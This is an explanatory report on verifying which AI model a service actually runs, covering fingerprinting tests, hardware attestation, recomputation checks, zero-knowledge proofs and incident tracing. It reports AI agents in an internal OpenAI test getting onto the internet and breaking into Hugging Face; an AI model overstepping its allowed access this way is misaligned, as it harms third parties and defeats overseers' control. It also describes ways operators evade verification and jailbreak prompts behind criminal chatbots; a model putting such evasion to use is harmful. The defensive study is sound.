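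Zhang and colleagues tested the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek at three popular resellers, for a total of 24 endpoints. They used LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match for the answers in a database of known models. At 11 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. At another three, it was the advertised model, but the match was unusually poor.

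Some of the mismatches look bad for the resellers. Two resellers advertised GPT-5, but their answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model that is far cheaper to run. Other mismatches are harder to interpret, because one endpoint for GPT-5-mini matched the full GPT-5 and one for GPT-4o-mini matched GPT-4o. A reseller would normally lose money by making those swaps, so a mistake by the tool may be more likely.

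Zhang and colleagues measured such mistakes by setting up six services, three honest and three dishonest. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time and missed the dishonest ones 5% of the time. For model equality testing, the figures were 4.67% and 18.67%. At a rate of 3%, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one failure on average, so chance alone is unlikely to explain 11 failures. But three honest services can't represent all the ways a real one might be set up.

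A difference in accuracy, speed or wording shows that an endpoint does not reproduce the official service, but not why. Zhang and colleagues describe evidence as consistent with substitution only when the fingerprint matches a specific other model, and even then they don't treat it as proof of what was running or of the reseller's intent. They also limit these findings to the three resellers they tested, so 45.83% can't be taken as the failure rate of the whole market.

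Zhang and colleagues found that the fingerprint for Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the advertised model at all three resellers, but accuracy on a medical exam was about 37%, compared with 84% for Google's official service. They suggest that the resellers may have used the real model but cut its reasoning budget to save money. If so, a researcher who relied on the answers would have been badly misled even though the weights were correct.

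### AgentProv and the problem of hidden prompts

Many services add their own instructions to every request. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the input token counts reported by 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, with the counts expected from each model's official chat template. The counts did not match at 44% of the endpoints, in some cases because the provider had inserted a hidden system prompt.

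To avoid mistaking such additions for a different model, AgentProv looks at which tools a model chooses and ignores the wording of its answers. Tools are outside programs that many models can now call, for example to send an email or create a calendar entry. The tester offers the model several tools that do the same job, makes a neutral request such as "schedule a meeting", and records which tool it picks. Because of their training, different models tend to pick different tools. The full test repeats 20 such situations 50 times each and costs less than a dollar.

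If $\varphi^R_k$ and $\varphi^S_k$ list how often the trusted copy and the service chose each option in situation $k$, the test statistic is the squared distance between the lists, added up over all 20 situations:

$$T=\sum_{k=1}^{20}\|\varphi^R_k-\varphi^S_k\|^2$$

The tester then shuffles the results within each situation to find out how large $T$ would be by chance, as in model equality testing. AgentProv distinguished the two models in all 630 possible pairs of 36 models, and it never reported a difference between two samples from the same model.

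Wang and colleagues then took five small models, left their weights alone, and added one of three system prompts. This table shows how many of the five models each test wrongly flagged as different:

| Added system prompt | Model equality test | Rank-based test | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens | 4 | 5 | 1 |
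| Total out of 15 | 10 (67%) | 8 (53%) | 1 (7%) |

AgentProv clearly did better, but with only 15 comparisons, its true error rate could be as high as about 30%. A version of LLMmap adapted for this experiment raised three false alarms (20%), so hidden prompts might also have caused some of the failures in the CISPA audit.

The three tests also gave different results on real services. AgentProv found no significant difference at seven of nine OpenRouter endpoints, while the rank-based test found none at two and the model equality test found none at one. Five of the nine endpoints showed signs of a hidden prompt, which could explain many of the conflicting results. Nobody outside the companies knows what the endpoints were running, so we can't tell which test was right. A test that is insensitive to small changes in wording might also miss a lightly quantized copy.

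### Saying what a test checks

Those 10 alarms out of 15 were false if the service had promised only to use certain weights, since the weights had not changed, but correct if it had promised the original model with nothing added, since somebody had added a system prompt. The model equality test checks the whole deployed configuration, whereas AgentProv tries to check mainly the weights. *Stemma* (2026), a newer test of descent, defines two services as related if their underlying models are related, even when their configurations differ.

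Testers should report which part of the configuration they meant to check, the trusted copy's settings, and which other changes could have produced the same result. A finding of "failed identity verification" is too vague to support an accusation. If the tester instead reports that the answers differ from those of the published weights at full precision with no system prompt, the company can respond, perhaps by disclosing its prompt so that the tester can add it to the trusted copy and repeat the comparison.

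A report of a test should give the date of the test, because a service can change its model the next day. An investigator who tests a service a week after it gave a harmful answer learns little about which model gave that answer.

All these tests assume that the service treats test queries the same as other queries. A provider that can recognize test queries can defeat the tests, so a pass is much stronger evidence against an accidental model swap than against a deliberate one. To rule out deception, an investigator would need evidence from the server itself, such as a report from trusted hardware.

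## Can a server prove which weights produced an answer?

A server can prove which weights produced an answer, but only if its operator cooperates. The operator can run the model on protected hardware that signs a report of what it has loaded, let a checker rerun a sample of requests, or attach a cryptographic proof to each answer. Protected hardware adds little overhead, but customers have to trust the companies that make the chips. A checker who reruns requests needs a copy of the weights. Cryptographic proofs avoid both problems, but producing one for a large model takes at least 70 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

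### Attestation by protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Intel's version, TDX, can hold a whole virtual machine, whose memory it encrypts with keys that the operator's system software never has. NVIDIA has extended this protection to its AI GPUs. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware also encrypts the links between the main processor and the GPU, and between GPUs.

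The hardware can produce an attestation, a signed report of the software it loaded. Suppose that the small company that advertises DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses such a server, and a customer wants to check the model before asking a question:

1. When the protected virtual machine starts, the processor computes a digest of the software it loads. This digest is called the measurement.
2. The server program reads the weight files, computes their digest, and adds it to the data that the processor will sign.
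3. The customer's program sends a random number, so that the company can't reuse an old report. The processor signs a report covering the measurement, the weights' digest, the random number, and a public key that the server program created for this connection. The GPU signs its own report.
4. The customer's program verifies the signatures, which trace back to Intel and NVIDIA. It compares the measurement with the published digest of the server program, and the weights' digest with the one from DeepSeek.
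5. If everything matches, the customer's program uses the public key to set up an encrypted connection and sends the question.

The key in step 5 connects the report to the answer. Without it, the company could show a genuine report from one server while generating the answer on another.

Without step 2, a company could attest the right server program and then give it an abliterated model, because the measurement in step 1 covers only the program, which is the same whichever weights it later loads. *Attestable Audit* (2026) explains that the customer can trust the digest the program computes in step 2 because the customer can inspect the program's source code and the measurement shows that this program is running.

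Likewise, the report covers the tokenizer, the chat template, the system prompt and any adapter only if the program includes their digests. A server can switch on an adapter after the customer has checked the report, so the program would have to refuse all adapters or state which one it used for each answer.

Someone also has to decide which digests are acceptable. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) notes that even when a connection is linked to an attested program, the application must still choose which software and models to approve. Customers of an open model can use the digest its developer publishes, but outsiders can learn very little from a closed model's digest. *Attestable Audit* therefore proposes an auditing program that also runs on protected hardware. The program loads the secret weights, runs a safety test, and certifies the score for the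 weights' digest. Customers can then confirm that the model answering them is the one that got the score.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, puts part of this into practice. Apple publishes the measurements of its server software in a public log, and an iPhone will send a request only to a server whose measurement is in the log.

Attestation slows the server only slightly. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one H100 GPU with and without protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, protection reduced output by about 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens a second. With a single request, the loss was 15%, but commercial services usually handle many requests at once.

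Attestation's main weakness is the hardware. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that customers have to trust the chip maker's root keys and firmware, and that the method doesn't extend to some other AI chips, such as Google's TPUs. The operator also has physical access to the machine and can tamper with it. In the TEE.fail attack, published in October 2025, academic researchers attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted keys that let them forge attestations. Attestation is therefore better evidence against an operator who cuts corners than against one prepared to tamper with the hardware.

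### Rerunning a sample of requests

A checker who has the advertised weights can rerun some requests and compare the results. Even an honest server's results won't match exactly because of rounding, so the checker has to distinguish rounding differences from the effects of a different model.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations in the model's last layer. It uses only the 128 largest, because rounding affects small activations the most. The server records these once every 32 tokens, compressed to 258 bytes. The checker then runs the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model in one pass, which is much faster than generating the answer token by token, and compares the same activations with the server's record.

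Computers store each of these numbers as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a string of digits. An answer fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits differ too much. These are the exponent results:

| What the server did | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Ran the right model on different GPUs or software | At most 28 |
| Added a short prompt to praise tacos in every answer | At least 67 |
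| Added a prompt to avoid discussing homelessness and poverty | At least 74 |
| Added a prompt to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| Ran a different model | At least 125 |

TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after seeing the error statistics from their experiments, so it might make errors on new models. The test of numerical precision was also easy, because it involved detecting 16-bit calculations passed off as 32-bit ones. Many services openly use 16 bits, and a customer is more likely to be given an 8-bit or 4-bit copy. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit calculations, and they expect slight fine-tuning and minor prompt changes to be harder to detect. The method is fast, however, adding about a quarter of a millisecond per token for the server and taking 81 milliseconds per check.

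*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that TOPLOC's fixed threshold fails to detect quantization. Its main method, Token-DiFR, checks the answer's tokens instead. To pick each token, a server usually adds random noise $g_i$, scaled by the temperature $T$, to the model's score $z_i$ for each candidate token $i$, then takes the candidate with the highest total, $z_i+Tg_i$. The noise is generated from a starting number called a seed, so a checker who knows the seed can reproduce the noise and predict almost every token.

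Suppose the next token completes "The cat sat on the" and the temperature is 1:

| Token | Score | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| rug | 4.6 | 0.5 | 5.1 |
| sofa | 3.0 | 0.1 | 3.1 |

The checker expects "mat". If the server wrote "rug", the gap is only 0.1, which a rounding difference could explain. If it wrote "sofa", the gap is 2.1, which is much more suspicious. With $\hat t$ as the expected token and $t$ as the one the server wrote, the gap is

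$$\delta=(z_{\hat t}+Tg_{\hat t})-(z_t+Tg_t)$$

The checker caps very large gaps and averages the rest over many tokens. Karvonen and colleagues tested this method, Token-DiFR, on three models with up to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens from each setup and a false positive rate of 1%. It distinguished 4-bit copies from the originals almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a server that kept the original weights but stored its intermediate results in 8 bits.

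Different hardware made small changes harder to find. For the largest model, Token-DiFR's basic version couldn't reliably tell a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the honest servers used a mix of GPUs. One common program gave results as far from the reference as the 8-bit storage did, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main set of honest servers. The false positive rate depends partly on which programs the checker accepts as honest.

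An operator can defeat TOPLOC by writing the answer with one model and then running the text through the advertised model to get the right activations. This saves little or no money, but it could help an operator hide an abliterated model. Token-DiFR would probably detect this, because the abliterated model's words would often differ from those the original weights would produce with the same seed.

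The number of requests to check depends on how often the operator cheats. If a share $p$ of answers come from an altered model and the checker reruns $n$ randomly chosen requests, the chance of picking at least one altered answer is $1-(1-p)^n$. For $p=1\%$ and $n=300$, that chance is about 95%. But if each check has a false positive rate of 1%, those 300 checks will produce about three false alarms, so the checker needs a stricter threshold or a second test before accusing the operator.

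Recomputation gives the operator little privacy, because the checker needs the weights and the whole prompt, including any hidden system prompt. Token-DiFR also requires the seed. For closed models, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes recording the activations between blocks of layers, then letting the customer recompute selected blocks inside protected hardware. This again requires trust in the chip maker.

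### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that an answer came from particular weights without revealing them. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short value tied to one set of weights. Each answer then comes with a proof that those weights produced it from the given prompt. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

It may seem surprising that checking a calculation can be easier than repeating it. A language model mostly multiplies matrices, and there is a simple way to check a claimed product $C=AB$. Pick a random vector $r$ and compare $Cr$ with $A(Br)$, which avoids multiplying the two matrices together. Suppose the operator claims that

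$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&6\\10&13\end{pmatrix}$$

and the checker picks $r=(1,2)$. The claimed product gives $Cr=(16,36)$. Multiplying $r$ by the second matrix gives $(2,7)$, and multiplying that by the first gives $(16,34)$. The results differ, so the claim is false (the 13 should be 12). A real proof also has to hide the weights and connect the calculations in all the layers, which makes it much more complicated.

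The best published result for a large model is FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights, of which it uses about 17 billion for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives these figures:

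- Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and the commitment covers about 16 million requests.
- One H100 GPU produces proofs for about 110 tokens a second.
- The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads.
- Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

At that rate, proving one cent's worth of GPU time would cost 72 to 94 cents. A customer could instead request proofs for a random 1% of answers after receiving them, which would roughly double the operator's GPU costs. The overhead may be lower for long answers, because Song says the comparison is with the time a server takes to read text, which is faster per token than writing it.

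The technology is improving quickly. In February 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues still considered such proofs infeasible for large models in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*. The only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, while FlashProve would take about nine seconds, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

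Some older estimates of proving time were too pessimistic. Ong and colleagues calculated that zkLLM, a system from 2024, would need 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights, allowing 986 seconds for each token. But *Sable* (2026) gives zkLLM's proving time as 30.2 trillionths of a second per weight per token. For this model, that comes to about 0.4 seconds per token, or 13 minutes for the whole answer.

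FlashProve's biggest limitation is that it proves a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, whereas most services use floating-point numbers. Song notes that the two versions can give different answers, especially in long texts. When that happens, an honest operator can't produce a proof for the answer it gave. Attestable, a startup that announced its own proof system in August 2026, also relies on whole-number arithmetic for now, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. The software could also contain mistakes. Anthropic's team proved the protocol's key security properties with the proof checker Lean, but they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

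Song's own system, FlashProve-Next, leaves the floating-point server unchanged and proves only a random sample of its calculations. At the default settings, an operator could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass, which is a serious drawback for safety. Lowering that limit to 10% would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. The system is also much slower so far, taking 450 seconds of GPU time for one proof with a model of only 0.6 billion weights.

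*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes another option, which gives up some secrecy by revealing the weights and activations along one path through the network. For the same 7-billion-weight model, committing to a calculation takes 5.8 milliseconds with this method, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one.

### Comparing the three kinds of proof

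| | Attestation | Recomputation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer must trust | The chip makers and the server program | The checker and its copy of the model | The cryptography and the checking software |
| Can the weights stay secret? | Yes | Not from the checker | Yes |
| Can the system prompt stay secret? | Yes | Not from the checker | Yes, if the system supports it |
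| Added cost | About 3% on a busy server | Very little for the server, plus one pass per sampled answer for the checker | 70 to 95 times the normal GPU time |
| Does it cover the system prompt and adapters? | Only if the program reports their digests | Yes, but it may miss small changes | Only if the commitment includes them |

Attestation seems the most practical choice today for most commercial services. Recomputation works well for open models when the operator will disclose its prompts, and a checker could use it to test an attested server without relying on the chip makers. Zero-knowledge proofs are probably worth the computation they currently require only for a small share of answers, or where neither side will trust the other's hardware.

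A digest or commitment shows that the weights are the same each time, but not what they can do. If an outside evaluator tests a closed model and gets proofs for its answers, customers can check that their own answers come from the same weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) also suggests using such proofs to help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Regulators would also need a reliable account of which chips the operator has and what those chips were running, because an operator could prove every answer from an approved model while running an unapproved one on other chips.

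### What if the operator refuses?

The main objection to all three methods is that a dishonest operator can decline to use them. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses this objection to argue for outside statistical tests, which need only the service's answers. Open models are a partial exception, because the noise disappears at a temperature of zero and a checker can then use Token-DiFR without a seed, provided there is no hidden prompt.

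Buyers and regulators can make proof a condition of doing business. A hospital could require attestation in its contract with an AI supplier, much as defense programs require configuration records from their contractors. A marketplace such as OpenRouter could label the endpoints that provide attestation, and a regulator could require it for services that make medical or financial decisions. A 3% loss of output is a weak reason for a supplier to turn down a large contract. Cai and colleagues consider adoption the main barrier, since operators need suitable hardware and must publish digests that customers can check.

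Such requirements work only on operators who need the customer or the license. Someone who runs an abliterated model for a criminal group, or for private use on a home computer, needs neither. As long as few honest services offer attestation, its absence is no reason to suspect an operator.

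## After an incident, can the harm be traced to a particular variant?

For about 53 hours in November 2026, people who requested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from the hosting company Prime Intellect could get answers from a different model. An unauthorized party had replaced a deployment behind the company's endpoint with an abliterated copy, one with its refusals largely removed. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* gives the period as 01:24 UTC on November 8 to 06:35 UTC on November 10. The company later worked out what kind of model had been running, but it kept no record of the model's answers. It therefore can't use its own files to trace a particular harmful answer to that model.

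### What Prime Intellect could reconstruct

The attacker used abliterated weights that anyone could download, and left the chat template, tokenizer and serving settings alone. Prime Intellect tested the altered weights on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and on τ-bench, which tests whether a model can use tools and follow rules. The change had not affected either score. On three sets of harmful requests, however, the refusals almost disappeared:

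| Test | Requests | Refused by the original | Refused by the altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 98 | 1 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 304 | 2 |
| HarmBench | 240 | 198 | 0 |

A customer who checked only the quality of the answers would have noticed nothing, but checking refusals would have taken little time or money. If the original model answers 2% of harmful requests, as it did on JailbreakBench, it has about a one in 125,000 chance of answering three in a row. Sending three harmful test requests an hour would have given the company strong evidence within about an hour, provided they reached the affected deployment. The attacker probably could not have singled out the test requests, because Prime Intellect found that none of the attacker's software read customers' requests. Comparing the digests of the loaded weights with DeepSeek's would also have revealed the change.

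The company has good evidence about its own machines. It recovered every version of the attacker's proxy (a program that relays requests), examined the disks and memory of every machine involved, and had records of the programs that ran during the attacker's sessions. It found no sign that anyone had recorded prompts or answers, altered other models or obtained customers' credentials.

Prime Intellect does not log requests, under a policy called zero data retention. This protects customers' privacy, but it prevents the company from counting the harmful requests that the altered model answered, or confirming that a given transcript came from it. Prime Intellect did contact all the affected customers, so it must have some record of who used the endpoint. It advised those who relied on the model's refusals to review their outputs from the period. If any of the model's answers still exist, those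 customers probably have them.

Prime Intellect did not explain how it found the change or how the attacker got in, and it gave no figure for the number of requests. It also didn't name the repository the altered weights came from or publish their digest. Hugging Face's front page alone lists two uncensored copies of this model, so outsiders who want to repeat the refusal tests can't be sure they are testing the right one.

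*Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the marketplace OpenRouter, which had sent traffic to the endpoint, emailed affected customers, and that one of them posted the email publicly. OpenRouter attributed the swap to "an attacker with administrative access". Traffic began to return to the original model at 05:38 UTC on November 10, almost an hour before the end of the period in the notice. During that time, a request could apparently have gone to either model, so even its exact time would not show which one answered. The article came out four days after the notice and doesn't explain how anyone discovered the swap either.

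### From a harmful answer to the people responsible

Suppose that police find instructions for making a poison in a suspect's saved chats, and that the chat app was using Prime Intellect's endpoint on November 9. To trace the instructions to a variant and then to the people behind it, investigators have to establish five links:

| Link | Evidence that can supply it | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
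| Answer to request | Logs kept by the app or the service | No logs, or an edited transcript |
| Request to server | Routing records, a signed connection to an attested server | Hidden resellers, or several deployments behind one endpoint |
| Server to weights | Digests recorded at loading, attestation, rerunning the request | Deleted files, or an adapter that nobody recorded |
| Weights to parent | Provenance records, weight fingerprints | Missing candidates, close siblings, distillation |
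| Parent to responsible party | Signatures, account and payment records | Throwaway accounts, stolen keys |

In this example, the link from server to weights is strong because Prime Intellect examined the machines. The link from the saved chat to a request is weak unless the app kept its own logs, because the suspect could have edited the chat.

Uncertainty builds up along the chain. If investigators are 90% sure of each of the five links, and the links are independent, they should be only 59% sure of the whole chain, because $0.9^5\approx0.59$. If one link is missing, great certainty about the other four can't make up for it. For instance, an excellent weight fingerprint doesn't help investigators who don't know which server produced the answer.

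If the suspect had run the model at home, no company would have logged the request and there would be no endpoint to test, so the suspect's computer would be the main evidence. If police seized it, they might find the weights, settings and chat history together, and a matching digest could identify the exact published file. This could be better evidence than most online services can provide. Without the computer, investigators would have only the text, which they couldn't link to a request or a machine.

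Text alone may show that someone used AI but not which model they used. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a criminal group's program that exploited a flaw to get around two-factor authentication. The code had many tutorial-style comments, textbook formatting and an invented severity score. Based on these features, Google's analysts had high confidence that an AI model had helped the group find and exploit the flaw. They didn't think the model was Google's own, Gemini, but they did not identify which one it was.

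### Requests that take an unexpected route

The company a customer pays may not be the one that runs the model. The CISPA audit found resellers whose answers did not match the advertised models, and later research found that some requests pass through companies the customer has never heard of.

The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports on research by the security company Dragos. Between July and November 2026, Dragos planted web links and login credentials in about two million prompts and waited for someone to use them. Each link or credential was unique, so any use of it showed which prompt someone had read.

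One planted credential went through a router, a service that passes requests on to other providers. The router was quietly forwarding some of its traffic to a marketplace where individuals sold access to models and logged the requests. Someone then tested the credential from a Mac on a home internet connection in France. Dragos also traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred unidentified systems, as well as a seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, enough for a detailed system prompt. In such a case, an investigator who trusted the router's public list of providers might inspect the wrong server.

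The research also found that attackers inside three providers had copied traffic for months, including some prompts that customers had marked for zero data retention. One Chinese AI lab opened the secret links in about two-thirds of the prompts sent to its models with this or a similar privacy setting. A policy against keeping logs can therefore leave investigators without records that attackers still have.

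Planted secrets are a good way to find out where requests go now, but they can't show where a request went last month if it didn't contain one.

### Identifying the models behind criminal tools

WormGPT was a chatbot for criminals that its creator launched in June 2023 and shut down that August. Others have since reused the name. Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, examined two later versions sold on Telegram and got them to reveal information about themselves. One's output indicated that it ran on Grok, a closed model from xAI, with a system prompt designed to get around Grok's refusals. The other's system prompt included an instruction not to answer as "the standard Mixtral model", and its output included technical details that matched Mixtral, an open model from Mistral AI.

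A chatbot's account of itself is weak evidence, but the instruction about Mixtral is stronger evidence because the operator presumably wrote it for the model and did not expect outsiders to see it. Simonovich was highly confident in this identification, but it covers only the model's family. The seller had probably also fine-tuned the model, and Simonovich could not compare weights through a chat window.

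In another case, investigators identified a particular variant. Cato Networks (2025) studied Nytheon AI, a collection of uncensored models offered on the anonymous Tor network. According to SC Media, Cato found that one of them, Nytheon Coder, came from a Llama 3.2 variant on Hugging Face with "uncensored" and "abliterated" in its name. The variant's maker intended it for fiction and roleplay. Other models in the collection came from Google's Gemma 3, Reka AI's Flash 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.

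The company that runs a model has evidence that outsiders lack. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that a hacking tool called Xanthorox ran on several outside products, including Gemini, although its sellers advertised it as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI". The edition also reports that Google disabled the accounts it had linked to the tool, accounts that would not have existed if the tool had been self-hosted.

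Malware that calls an online model usually has to name the model in its request. The Hacker News (2025) reported that in July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described LAMEHUG, malware that used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct to write commands for infected computers. It reached the model through Hugging Face's online service. MITRE, which keeps a public catalog of attack methods, links LAMEHUG to the hacking group APT28. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that PROMPTSPY, malware for Android phones, sends its requests to gemini-2.5-flash-lite. The name in such a request is strong evidence of which model the malware's author meant to use, but the service's own records would be better evidence of which weights produced the response.

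Tracing an incident to a particular model can depend heavily on the operator. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July 2026 intrusion in which AI agents broke into the company's systems and left more than 17,000 events in its logs. From these, the company worked out the timeline and which credentials were involved, but it could not identify the model. It considered two possibilities, a hosted model whose restrictions someone had bypassed or an open model without restrictions.

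Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with their refusals deliberately reduced. During this internal test, the models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers. No outside fingerprint database could have identified the unreleased model, because nobody outside OpenAI had a copy to compare.

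### Why a fingerprint cannot search three million models

Investigators who have seized the weights of a criminal tool could look for the published variant that its makers started from by comparing the weights with every model on Hugging Face. modelDNA reported no false relationships in 107 comparisons between unrelated models, but that result may not show that it is accurate enough for this search.

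If a test has a false positive rate $f$, the chance that it makes no errors in 107 independent trials is $(1-f)^{107}$. The highest rate that would still give a clean record 5% of the time is

$$f=1-0.05^{1/107}\approx0.028$$

At that rate, a search of the 2.9 million repositories that Bin Adil and Aamir counted would produce about 80,000 false matches.

This is an upper limit. The real rate may be far lower, but 107 trials are too few to show that. modelDNA would need about 8.7 million independent comparisons without an error to show, with the same confidence, that a full search would produce less than one false match on average.

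The 107 trials were not fully independent either, since they reused about 20 models. If they counted as only 20 independent trials, the same formula would allow a false positive rate of up to 14%.

The test is much more useful when other evidence has already narrowed the field. Suppose that exactly one of $N$ candidates is the source, that all are equally likely at first, and that the test always recognizes the true source. The chance that a matching candidate is the right one is then

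$$\frac{1}{1+(N-1)f}$$

| Number of candidates | Chance that a match is right if $f$ = 2.8% | If $f$ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 65% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 3.5% | 50% |
| 11,598 | 0.3% | 8% |
| 2.9 million | 0.001% | 0.03% |

The third row is the number of uncensored models that *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified among 17,104 language models on Hugging Face. The researchers' program started with models and datasets they had already labeled, then used how the models were related to label the rest. The researchers checked 84 randomly chosen results and confirmed them all. There are probably more uncensored models now, so restricting the search to them still leaves far too many candidates. Investigators would need something more specific, such as a download in the suspect's browser history or a limit on the model's size set by the seized hardware.

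Digests don't have this problem, so investigators can safely search every published file for an exact copy, and they should do this first.

If there is no exact copy, the suspect model will be harder to tell apart from its close relatives than from unrelated models. Bin Adil and Aamir left out comparisons between a model and the wrong parent from the right family, such as Zephyr and a later version of Mistral, because those models are related. In a criminal case, a fingerprint could correctly match the seized weights to a base model and to thousands of its other descendants. Investigators would then have to look for the candidate whose weights differ least from the seized ones, and two siblings might be almost equally close.

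### Descent, causation and blame

Even a certain match shows only that one model was derived from another. Nytheon Coder, for example, came from a variant that someone had made for writing fiction. That origin doesn't show that the variant made any particular crime possible, because the tool's makers had thousands of other uncensored models to choose from. It also doesn't show that the variant's maker did anything wrong.

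Whether a variant caused a harm depends on what would have happened without it. Prime Intellect's tests allow a rough estimate for the November substitution. The original model failed to refuse 42 of the 240 HarmBench requests, while the altered copy refused none. If someone got an answer to such a request during the substitution, there is about an 18% chance that the original would have answered too, or about 3% based on the StrongREJECT results. The substitution was therefore probably the reason for the answer. But the answer may have been useless, or the person who received it may have ignored it or found the same information elsewhere.

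OECD's *Mainstream AI Models Hijacked for Cybercrime via WormGPT Variants* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classifies the case as an incident because the use of Grok and Mixtral had "directly led to harms associated with cybercrime". This claim goes further than the evidence from Simonovich's study. He showed that the tools would write phishing emails and password-stealing scripts on request, but he did not trace an attack on a particular victim to either tool.

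Blame depends on what people did, what they knew and what they could have prevented. In the Prime Intellect case, it could fall on the attacker, the hosting company, the uploader of the abliterated weights, DeepSeek, and any customer who asked for something harmful. Comparing weights can't divide responsibility among them, because the weights are the same whoever is to blame. The attacker's role is clear, but judging the hosting company's would require knowing how the attacker got in.

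### What an incident report should record about the model

Grok and Mixtral are both names for several models, so a report that gives only those names doesn't tell another investigator which weights to examine. The cases above suggest that a report should include:

- **The model's name and its digests.** The report should give the name that the service displayed, and separately the digests of the weight files and any adapters. Prime Intellect could still publish the digests of the altered weights, which anyone can already download.
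- **The rest of the deployed configuration.** This includes any filters on requests and answers. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face with reduced refusals and without the filters that OpenAI normally uses to block dangerous hacking, so "GPT-5.6 Sol" alone would be misleading.
- **Times and routes.** A report should give the start and end of the incident, any period when two models shared the traffic, and every company that handled the request.
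- **The basis for the identification.** A file match, a provider's log, a fingerprint and a chatbot's own answer deserve very different levels of confidence.
- **What survives.** Investigators need to know who has copies of the weights and logs. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted its unreleased model and restricted researchers' access to it. If the copy is intact, outside experts could still test it.

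Where a fact is unknown, the report should state this and not fill the gap with the advertised name.

For fingerprints, Bin Adil and Aamir propose the cautious wording that the weights "are statistically consistent with derivation from" a named model. They publish each score alongside the scores of unrelated models and let anyone repeat the comparison with the same version of the database. This would have helped in the Pangu dispute.

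Hosting companies could automatically create much of this record, in a format such as CycloneDX, whenever they deploy a model. They should store it somewhere that the server's administrators can't alter, because an attacker with administrative access might otherwise delete it.

Recording the requests is harder to reconcile with zero data retention. As a compromise, the server could send the customer a signed receipt with each answer, and the company would not have to keep anything. The receipt would contain the time, the digest of the weights, and a single digest of the prompt and answer together. A customer who later reported a harmful answer could hand over the transcript and the receipt, and an investigator could recompute the second digest from the transcript to check that it matches the receipt.

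An attacker who controlled the server might be able to make it sign false receipts, so the digest of the weights should come from protected hardware. Receipts would also help only if customers kept them. A company whose chatbot had harmed someone might keep them, but a criminal whom the model had helped would have good reason to delete the receipt and the answer.

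## Which parts of configuration management work without control over the modifiers?

Identification works wherever someone has a model's files, no matter who modified them. Change management, status accounting and audits also need an organization that controls the servers, or a customer or regulator with leverage over that organization. A hospital can apply all four functions to the models on its own computers and can demand most of them from a supplier. A public repository such as Hugging Face can apply parts of them to the files it hosts. Almost none of these functions can be applied to copies that people run privately until police seize the computer.

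| Function | Counterpart for AI models | Own deployments | Supplier under contract | Public repository | Private copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | A digest in place of a part number | Yes | Yes, if the supplier discloses digests | Yes, for hosted files | Only after someone obtains the files |
| Change management | Approval before a server may load a new digest | Yes | Yes, if the contract requires it | Only over what the site agrees to host | None |
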